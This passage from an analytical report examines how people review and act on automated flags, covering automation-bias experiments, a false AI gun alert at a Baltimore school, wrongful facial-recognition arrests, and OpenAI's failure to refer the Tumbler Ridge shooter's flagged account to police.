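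Professional training may help more. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a target-identification task and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Everyone made an identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to bias than the public and judged better when to trust the algorithm. West Point teaches cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, but cadets differ from the public in other ways too, so the training may not be the cause.

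*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that both experts and beginners become complacent when they have several tasks to do at once, and that simple practice doesn't fix this. Immediate feedback made predictions less accurate in Green and Chen's study. When people learned the outcome of each case straight after predicting it, they began to predict risks of 0% or 100%, as if they should have known what would happen.

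Having people judge a case before they see the machine's assessment has the best experimental support. Green and Chen tested this on 1,156 people predicting pretrial outcomes and 732 predicting whether borrowers would repay loans. They measured how much of the performance gap between unaided people and the risk score each method closed.

| How people saw the risk score | Gap closed, pretrial | Gap closed, loans |
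|---|---|---|
| Score shown from the start | 46% | 68% |
| Own prediction first, then the score | 60% | 82% |
| Score shown from the start, with the outcome after each prediction | 1% | 33% |

The racial disparity in how much the risk score raised people's estimates also fell by about 80% when they made their own judgment first. But they still did worse than the score alone and got no better at telling when it was wrong. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study had also judged each image before seeing the AI's estimate, although two weeks earlier, and some still abandoned correct answers.

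The method takes time because reviewers must form a view of every case before they get any help. As with blind review, the organisation would also have to mix in unflagged cases, which would give reviewers a chance to find dangers the detector had missed.

### When do reviewers correct the machine?

Reviewers do best when they have information or skill that the machine lacks. In Allegheny County, call workers noticed some of the faulty risk scores because they could look up the correct family records. People classifying birds had no extra records, but they could spot some of the AI's mistakes because they were better at recognising birds.

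The eye-tracking study shows that reviewers can also reject false alarms using the same images as the detector. Each mark showed readers where to look, and they could judge that spot. When the AI missed a cancer, there was no mark, so readers had to find it in an image the AI had apparently cleared. An organisation that wants people to catch dangers the detector misses therefore needs to give them time to search unflagged cases, and preferably let them look before they see the detector's result.

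In live use, reviewers may defer less than they do in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than chance. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying its assessments. But the researchers didn't plant errors in the chatbot's reports, so the trial can't show how many errors the doctors would have caught.

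## How do flags lead to action that nobody decided on?

People may still act on a wrong flag after a reviewer has rejected it. Organisations often send the same flag to several people, some of them in other organisations, and those people may not know what the reviewer decided. Testing how well reviewers judge flags would not reveal this problem, because it can happen even when they judge every flag correctly.

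### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. An AI system flagged something in his hand as a possible gun. School safety staff cancelled the alert, but someone still called the police afterwards, and officers arrived about twenty minutes after the flag. Allen told WMAR that they pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

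The system was Gun Detect, made by the Virginia company Omnilert. It searches images from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Omnilert's monitoring staff review alerts that meet a set threshold before passing them to the school district. Under the rules in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety then validate or cancel each alert. They notify the police if they validate it, and nobody should take further action if they cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

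The district published this timeline of the evening:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police department liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
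| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers had the authority to decide, and did so correctly within about two minutes. Kenwood would count as a success in an audit of override rates.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and sent its findings to the district in November 2025. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects its software had initially flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. Fewer than one in 2,500 initial detections therefore led to a case for the police. Some of the other alerts were not mistakes, because they showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A low share is also to be expected because guns at schools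 are rare.

The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and to an object extending slightly beyond his fingers, rather than to the bag of chips itself. The office also found no racial bias, noting that the software does not consider race, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Allen's grandfather disputes this. Software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about one group than another, so settling the question would require comparing false alerts between groups.

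### Why didn't the cancellation stop the police?

The alert went to fifteen people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal received it as a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in a separate text. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The principal told investigators that they had tried to reach safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police reported clearing the school grounds.

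A cancelled alert can still cause harm if even one recipient misses the cancellation and acts on the alert. If each recipient had a one in 10,000 chance of missing a given cancellation and calling the police, sending 2,000 cancelled alerts to 15 people would result in an expected three mistaken calls (15 × 2,000 / 10,000). Sending them to five people would reduce that to one. The inspector general therefore recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

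The "for awareness" label made this worse. The district's rules gave the principal no part in validating the alert, but a principal who receives a picture of what may be a gun at the school is unlikely to treat it as background information, because a student could die if they did nothing. The district expected administrators with concerns to contact its central safety staff. The principal said they had tried to reach that staff, and then called an officer they knew.

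It is unclear how well staff understood the rules. The district said it had trained principals in person before activating the system, but it gave the inspector general no attendance logs, so investigators could not verify this. The investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and provided no individual training.

The message also became more certain as people passed it on. Omnilert's alert concerned an object that might be a firearm, and the district emphasises that alerts are "based on objects, not individuals". By the time the first officer arrived, this had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer who hears about an armed person has a reason to arrive with a gun drawn, but might have walked over and looked if told that a camera had flagged an object and safety staff had cancelled the alert.

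Each person in the chain also had some reason to believe that somebody else had checked. Omnilert's staff had forwarded the image, the principal was reporting it from the school, and the precinct heard about it from a fellow officer. But a principal's report adds no evidence if the principal has only seen the same image. The district's timeline doesn't show the resource officer or the precinct checking whether the alert was still active. The police department could have found out from its own liaison, who had helped cancel the alert eleven minutes before the principal reported it.

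Once the police were involved, the district could do little to correct the mistake. The staff who could cancel an alert had no authority to recall the officers responding to it. According to WMAR, the inspector general found that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved, which can create dangerous situations.

### The lawsuit and the responses

In November 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board, and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* describes their allegation that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, without checking whether the alert was still active, and that the officer forwarded the screenshot to police. If so, this would help explain why the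 cancellation didn't prevent the police response, because a screenshot doesn't change when somebody cancels the alert.

The students also allege that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun, that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error, and that police stopped and searched them unlawfully. No court has tested these claims. Matthews notes that the complaint calls more than 99% of the district's alerts false positives, a stronger claim than the inspector general's finding that fewer than 1% required police notification.

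Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. That fairly describes what the software did, but it leaves out the company's own staff, who could have stopped the alert before it reached the district. It also treats human review as the end of the process, even though the review at Kenwood had no effect on the outcome.

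The district and the police defended the initial alert process but acknowledged problems with how staff handled the cancellation. The district accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which include twice-yearly training and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so everyone sees an alert in the same format. It retrained administrators in November 2025. After the students sued, the district still defended the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

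Retraining depends on a frightened person remembering the procedure, perhaps a year later. The students' lawyers propose changes that rely less on memory. Cancellations would reach the police dispatch system automatically, dispatchers would have to verify an alert's status before sending officers, and officers would learn that a call had come from an AI alert. The lawyers also want the designated reviewers to agree before anyone can override a cancellation. This last change is risky because reviewers can wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal who sees a gun should be able to call the police at once, but the dispatcher should also learn that trained staff looked at the image and disagreed.

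Schools also have reason to fear a missed gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student, at Antioch High School in Nashville before killing himself. The school's Omnilert system didn't detect the gun. A district spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* blamed the position of the cameras, and GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* reports a similar explanation from Omnilert's chief executive.

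In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. The suit alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit detection, but no court has established this. No alert reached reviewers at Antioch before the shooting, so better procedures for passing on alerts and cancellations would not have helped. A school that relies on such a system therefore needs other ways for people to report a gun, and those reports should not wait for the software to detect it.

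### When a face match is only a lead

Facial recognition can lead to an arrest in a similar way, although over weeks or months instead of minutes. Police take an image of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, and software compares it with a database of driving licence photos, mugshots or pictures from the internet. The software then ranks people by how closely their faces resemble the suspect's. If the real offender isn't in the database, it still produces a list with someone at the top, even though everyone on it is innocent of the crime.

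For this reason, many American police forces treat a match only as an investigative lead. It does not give detectives probable cause, the reasonable basis for suspicion that US law requires for an arrest. Before making an arrest, detectives are supposed to find other evidence, such as fingerprints, phone location records or stolen goods.

Robert Williams's case shows how that can fail. In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still of the thief from the shop's video through facial recognition software. As Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2024, the software returned 243 photos, and an old driving licence photo of Williams ranked ninth. The person running the search judged him the best match and sent his name to a Detroit detective. The accompanying report carried a warning in capital letters that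 it was neither a positive identification nor probable cause to arrest.

The detective put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the shop's video but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams, and police used her choice to get a warrant. In January 2020, officers arrested him on his lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters.

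Each person had less reason to doubt the result than the one before. The analyst could see eight better-ranked candidates and over two hundred others. The detective received one name with a warning. The arresting officers had a warrant, so they had no reason to ask how the case had begun. As with the Kenwood alert, a possible resemblance had become a report about a particular suspect.

The police were also slow to correct the error. During questioning, Williams held the picture of the thief beside his own face, and one detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. But Williams was already in custody on a warrant, and the detectives told him he was not free to go. The police held him until that evening, about 30 hours after the arrest.

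In another case, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid in November 2022 over thefts of designer handbags in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He spent nearly a week in jail. The detective had used a facial recognition match, but the warrant application attributed the identification only to a "credible source". A judge would naturally take that phrase to mean a person. Without knowing that software had produced the name, the judge couldn't ask how good the image was or what other evidence supported the match.

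### Why a line-up doesn't confirm a match

Detectives often treat a witness's choice from a photo line-up as the further evidence that the rule requires. But the software selected the suspect because he looks like the person in the image, so a witness may choose him for the same reason even if he is innocent. The other people in the line-up usually match him only in general traits, such as age, sex and build.

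How much a choice should increase suspicion depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one:

odds of guilt after = odds before × P(picked if guilty) / P(picked if innocent)

Suppose the other evidence gives a 20% chance that the suspect is guilty, or odds of 1 to 4, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police found the suspect through a tip unrelated to his appearance, witnesses might pick him only 10% of the time when he is innocent. A witness's pick would then multiply the odds of guilt by six, raising the chance to 60%. If software found him because he closely resembles the offender, witnesses might pick him 50% of the time when he is innocent. The same pick would then multiply the odds by only 1.2, raising the chance to about 23%.

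Williams's line-up was even weaker because the contractor had seen only the video. She compared the same recorded face with photographs, much as the software and the analyst had done. An officer who compares the two pictures also repeats that comparison. The EU's AI Act generally requires two people to confirm such matches separately, but the same resemblance could mislead both.

Witnesses who were present can also make this mistake. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Software had matched her to a woman on a petrol station's video, and the victim then picked her from a line-up that used a mugshot about eight years old. Police held her for around 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the charges the following month. The detective could have looked for evidence outside the photographs by asking the victim whether the woman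 had been visibly pregnant.

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial recognition result or a line-up that directly follows one. Before holding a line-up, police need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

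The rule on line-ups matters most, because Detroit's detectives could previously say that they had a witness as well as a match. But it applies only to Detroit. In January 2025, the *Washington Post* reported on records from 23 police departments, 15 of which, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by facial recognition without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. This doesn't mean that most such arrests were wrong, and the known cases can't provide an error rate, since a person may never learn that software suggested their name.

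### Arrests in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation to Robert Williams) after a woman reported that a delivery worker had exposed himself to her. Facial recognition produced several possible matches, and the woman chose Williams from a line-up. She had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than Williams. Williams's phone records placed him miles away at the time of the incident. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

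The line-up photographs couldn't show height or weight, so the woman could choose a man who didn't fit her description. The police had that description from the start, and it was better evidence about this suspect than a second comparison of faces. They could also have checked the phone records before arresting him.

The *Guardian* reported that police in Southampton, England, arrested Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 over a burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, after a facial recognition search. Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, said the arrest was based on officers' own visual assessment after the match. The officers had therefore agreed with the software, but their assessment relied on the same resemblance that the software had found.

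In the case with the longest detention, one police force relied on a facial recognition search run by another. A detective in Fargo, North Dakota, was investigating a woman who had used a false military ID to withdraw money from banks. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the suspect's image through facial recognition software and passed on the name of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. The Fargo detective compared images of the suspect with Lipps's licence photo and social media pictures and concluded that they showed the same woman.

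Officers arrested Lipps at home in July 2025. She spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail before anyone took her to North Dakota, where her lawyer obtained bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She was released on Christmas Eve, more than five months after her arrest. Fargo's police chief later said the department's leaders had not known West Fargo was using its own facial recognition system, and barred detectives from relying on that system.

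## What happens when people decline to act on a correct warning?

Police acted on wrong flags at Kenwood High School and in the face-matching cases, but people can also do too little about a correct one. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account. Staff reviewed and banned the account, but OpenAI didn't tell the police.

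### The review in June 2025

Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the review in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The software sent the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI found a violation and closed the account, but did not refer the case because, O'Leary wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

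Staff disagreed about this at the time. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* reports that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police.

An audit of override rates would count this case as agreement, because the reviewers upheld the flag. But the ban did nothing about the danger outside OpenAI's service, and it didn't even keep the attacker off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. The company found that account only after her name became public.

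Outsiders can't judge how strong the warning was because nobody has published the conversations. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI refused the province's request for them. According to one of the families' lawsuits, the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The flag was correct in that the account needed attention, but it wasn't a prediction that the user would attack a school.

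### How OpenAI's rule changed

By the time O'Leary wrote, OpenAI had loosened its rule. Reviewers can now refer a case in which the target, the means and the timing are missing, because people who plan violence may never type these into a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary stated that under the new rule, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

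She dated the change to "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company didn't answer when asked for the exact date. "Several months" before late February suggests that the new rule was in force before the attack. If so, OpenAI had a rule that would have led it to refer the account, but evidently didn't apply it to this old case in time.

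In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him such reassessments were already under way (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A company that loosens its referral rule should immediately reassess the cases it flagged under the old rule, starting with those it came closest to referring.

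OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and look for patterns in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

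The new wording also sounds firmer. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* summarises the policy OpenAI described in 2025, under which it might refer threats of serious harm in extreme cases. In the April text, OpenAI states that it does refer cases that meet its standard. Reviewers still have to judge what counts as imminent and credible, and OpenAI hasn't published the structured criteria they use.

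On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and said that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. O'Leary's letter put ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, so 200 referrals would be about one per million users at most. Referrals are therefore rare, but their rarity doesn't show whether OpenAI referred the right people.

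OpenAI cited the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life. But if the lawyer is right, the missing replies might have shown whether the man was making plans or playing out a story.

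OpenAI is also adding measures that don't involve the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence. These alerts give reviewers another option when a case worries them but doesn't meet the standard for a referral.

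### Anthropic's referrals

In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic reported her conversation with its chatbot, Claude. She had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and later mentioned getting a new gun. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes a Tom's Hardware article about the arrest report. According to that report, Anthropic monitors chats for threats and can pass serious cases to a human team, which chose to tell the police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism.

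The alleged messages named a target and a weapon, so they might have come close to meeting even OpenAI's older standard. Unlike Tumbler Ridge, the case also raises the question of whether words typed to a chatbot as a kind of diary amount to a threat.

Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September, permits disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 gives a narrower standard for emergencies, which requires danger of death or serious physical injury.

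| | OpenAI, June 2025 | OpenAI, April 2026 | Anthropic's privacy policy, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Credible and imminent planning | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm |
| Target, means and timing | Reviewers apparently looked for these | The user need not mention them | No mention |
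| Must the harm be imminent? | Yes | Yes | No such condition |

Anthropic's written policy is broader, since it covers property and harm that isn't imminent. But it describes what the company may disclose, so it is a weaker guide to what its reviewers will do. The public also knows less about how often Anthropic refers people. Its report lists no emergency requests from police in late 2025 and doesn't count referrals Anthropic starts itself.

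### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April. On 2 September, students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints. British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September to make OpenAI pay public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. No court has tested any of these allegations.

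The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. Complaints from people at the school, described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the reviewers. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team had taken part in the decision. He also denied that political or public relations concerns play any role, and said that the investigators and lawyers who handle referrals report to him.

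This dispute is about who made the decision. If the plaintiffs are right, the people who had read the conversations could only recommend a referral, and executives with an interest in protecting the company made the choice. A company would fix that by giving reviewers authority to refer cases. If Kwon is right, specialists applied a rule that turned out to be too strict, and a company would fix that by changing the rule.

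OpenAI has so far argued mainly, in motions to dismiss, that British Columbia's courts should hear the cases because the attack involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company also pointed to the witnesses and records in the province. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

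The province's first claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 ruling by California's Supreme Court. A patient had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist informed the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

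Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied this duty to an AI company. A therapist examines a patient in person and may learn who is in danger. OpenAI's reviewers had only text and account data, and it is unclear whether the messages identified anyone in danger. But the reviewers were assessing whether this user was dangerous enough to report, which is the same question a court would ask. *Tarasoff* also shows that a report to the police may not be enough.

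The province also alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. A company that never looked for threats would be less exposed to this claim, so a ruling against OpenAI could discourage other companies from monitoring at all unless the law also requires it.

### What Bill C-34 would require

Canada has no general law requiring AI companies to report dangerous users. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill would require operators of regulated chatbots to reduce the risk of harmful content and harmful behaviour by the chatbot, and to take "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations", according to its summary (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* describes these measures as protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence.

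The summary doesn't specify how dangerous a user must seem before a company calls the police. The bill allows for regulations on emergency measures, and a new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact law enforcement, according to GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*. Whether the bill would have changed the outcome at Tumbler Ridge therefore depends on regulations and guidance that don't exist yet.

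The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the maximum administrative penalty at 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Criminal fines for the worst offences could reach 20 million dollars or 5%. Companies could defend themselves by showing due diligence. As of 5 December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

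### Will reviewers start referring everyone?

After Tumbler Ridge, a reviewer who dismisses a flag has to imagine explaining that choice in court, while one who refers a harmless user will probably never hear about it again. The police visit, find nothing and leave, and the user may not know why they came. In its policy on government data requests, OpenAI generally promises to notify users when a government demands their data, except in cases such as emergencies (OpenAI, 2026). That promise doesn't cover referrals that OpenAI starts itself.

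Let p be the chance that a flagged user will attack someone. Let M be the trouble a company expects if it stays silent and the attack happens, and N the trouble it expects if it refers a harmless user. Referring the user is safer for the company when:

p × M > (1 − p) × N

This resembles the earlier rule for setting thresholds, with blame in place of harm. Suppose the public considers a missed attack 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit. A reviewer acting for the public would refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. But if only one needless visit in a hundred causes trouble for the company, N is a hundred times smaller, and the company's best threshold is about 0.001%. Reviewers following that threshold would forward flags they think are almost certainly false.

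Other pressures discourage reporting. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes how many users objected when OpenAI revealed in 2025 that it might report conversations. Reuters' *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026) reports that the families' lawsuits allege OpenAI's leaders kept quiet partly because a referral would have exposed how many violent conversations take place on ChatGPT. The public also doesn't always learn about missed warnings. The Associated Press (2026) reports that OpenAI itself approached the police about the banned account after the attack, but a less open company might have said nothing.

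The figure of 200 referrals doesn't show which pressure is stronger. If reviewers investigated 20,000 serious cases that quarter, they referred 1% of them and were still being selective. If they investigated 210, they referred nearly all of them, which could mean either that they had stopped being selective or that earlier stages had removed the weak cases. Outsiders could tell the difference only if OpenAI published the number of cases at each stage and what the police found. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including these figures.

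If reviewers referred every flag, the detector would in effect decide whom the police hear about, as already happens when companies report some child-abuse images without anyone viewing them. The police could still decide what to do, and they may know things that OpenAI doesn't, such as whether there are guns in the home or whether officers have visited before. But an officer who hears that an AI company has reported a possible school shooter can hardly ignore it, and may reasonably assume that experts at the company found the threat convincing. That assumption would be wrong if the reviewer had referred the case only to be safe.

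### Privacy and public safety

People tell chatbots things they would hesitate to tell anyone else. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a police visit may stop talking about them, and the chatbot can then no longer steer that person towards help. Crime fiction writers and people venting anger after a divorce also write alarming things. A police visit could frighten them, or endanger them if officers arrive expecting a gunman.

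Referrals also bypass a legal protection. When American police request the content of a user's conversations, OpenAI's policy generally requires a warrant or equivalent, so a judge will usually have reviewed the grounds first. No judge is involved when OpenAI sends the content on its own initiative. Canada's constitutional protection against unreasonable search restrains the state rather than private companies, but a law that pushed companies to report users would make the state partly responsible for those reports. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists this protection and freedom of expression among the rights the bill engages.

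An *Epoch Times* article on the bill's AI provisions argues that unclear duties combined with large fines will push companies to do more than the law requires. The article gives no data on how companies behave, but its prediction follows from the incentives above. A clear standard would weaken the effect, because a company could show it had met the standard even if a user it didn't report later attacked someone.

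British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants the federal government to set such a standard. He argues that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for missing them. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are those who make money from them. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge, and on this view, preventing another attack would justify some unnecessary police visits.

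Giansante adds that banks must already report suspicious transactions and that health professionals must report patients who pose a serious threat. The comparison with banks supports a legal duty to report, but also shows that a good one would need independent review before anyone confronts the person reported. Public investigators can study a bank's report before anyone confronts the customer, whereas a chatbot company's report may go straight to a police force that has to respond within hours. Giansante reports that Solomon and Altman discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone contacts the police. Those experts could provide independent review if they could work fast enough.

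In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, recommends that, as a first step, the law require AI companies to publish their safety and escalation policies. Users would then know what could lead to a referral. If OpenAI's old rule had been public, experts could have criticised it before the attack. Publication would also help a careful attacker avoid suspicious phrases, though many people who reveal violent plans to a chatbot are presumably less careful. Disclosure alone wouldn't stop a company from keeping a bad rule.

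### Was the rule wrong at the time?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those told an outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't, and most seemed unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Anyone who reads the June 2025 conversations now will know what happened afterward, and violent passages that once looked like fantasy may look like a plan.

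Any referral rule short of reporting everyone will miss some attacks, so one missed attack doesn't prove that the rule was bad. Whether the reviewers should have referred this account depends on how it compared with others at the time. Suppose OpenAI banned 2,000 accounts for violent content that year and one user went on to kill. If all the accounts looked equally worrying, each had a 0.05% chance of belonging to the killer, below the 0.1% threshold in the example above. If this account was among the 50 most worrying, and the killer was certain to be in that group, the chance was 2% and the reviewers should have referred it.

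The best evidence is what people wrote before the attack. If reviewers recorded in June 2025 that the account met the rule and somebody overruled them, the company applied the rule wrongly. If they recorded that the user seemed dangerous but had named no date or target, the rule itself was probably too strict. Hindsight couldn't have influenced the staff who urged a referral, but their warning would be weaker evidence if they had urged referrals just as strongly for hundreds of users who never hurt anyone.

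O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account today is weaker evidence, because the people who made that judgement knew the outcome. A blind review would be more convincing. OpenAI could remove identifying details from the conversations, mix them with those from 200 other accounts it banned that summer, and give them all to outside experts without revealing what any of the users did later. The experts would apply the old rule and then the new one.

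If most of the experts found that the Tumbler Ridge account met the old rule, OpenAI had misapplied it. If the account met only the new rule, along with perhaps five others, OpenAI had missed a serious danger under the old rule that it could have caught with few extra referrals. If it met only the new rule along with a hundred others, catching it would have meant reporting about half of the sample, and the old rule would be easier to defend. The test would work best before a court makes the conversations public, because experts who recognised the case would know how it ended.

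## What happens when there are too many flags or too little time?

Twenty reviewers who each spend six hours a day on flagged cases have 120 hours between them. If 10,000 flags arrive that day, each gets about 43 seconds. If the reviewers spend ten minutes on each case, they finish 720, or about 7%. Giving every flag ten minutes would take 278 reviewers.

An organisation that can't hire that many people can raise the threshold, hurry the review or automate it.

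| Way out | What people do | What happens to the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Spend ten minutes on each of the 720 highest-scoring cases | People decide those cases, but the default outcome settles the other 9,280 |
| Hurry the review | Spend 43 seconds on each of the 10,000 | People officially decide everything, but may confirm flags they had no time to check |
| Automate the review | See only the cases that a second AI system passes on | Software decides the cases it closes |

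Suppose 200 of the 10,000 flagged cases are dangerous and 120 of those are among the top 720. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each of the top 720 and catch 90% of the dangers they see, they catch 108. If they spend 43 seconds on each of the 10,000 and catch 60%, they catch 120. But the hurried reviewers might also act wrongly on 5% of the 9,800 harmless cases, or 490 people, while the careful ones might do so on 1% of the 600 harmless cases they see, or six people.

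Letting cases wait doesn't solve the problem. If reviewers take 50 seconds per case instead of 43, they finish 8,640 a day and the backlog grows by 1,360 every day. Each case's default outcome applies until somebody reviews it.

More staff or fewer flags can fix a shortage of reviewers. Neither helps much when a single case needs an answer within seconds, because a reviewer still needs time to read it.

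### Sepsis alerts and alarm fatigue

Hospitals have struggled with both problems in detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a sepsis detector in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The detector gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes the hospital's threshold.

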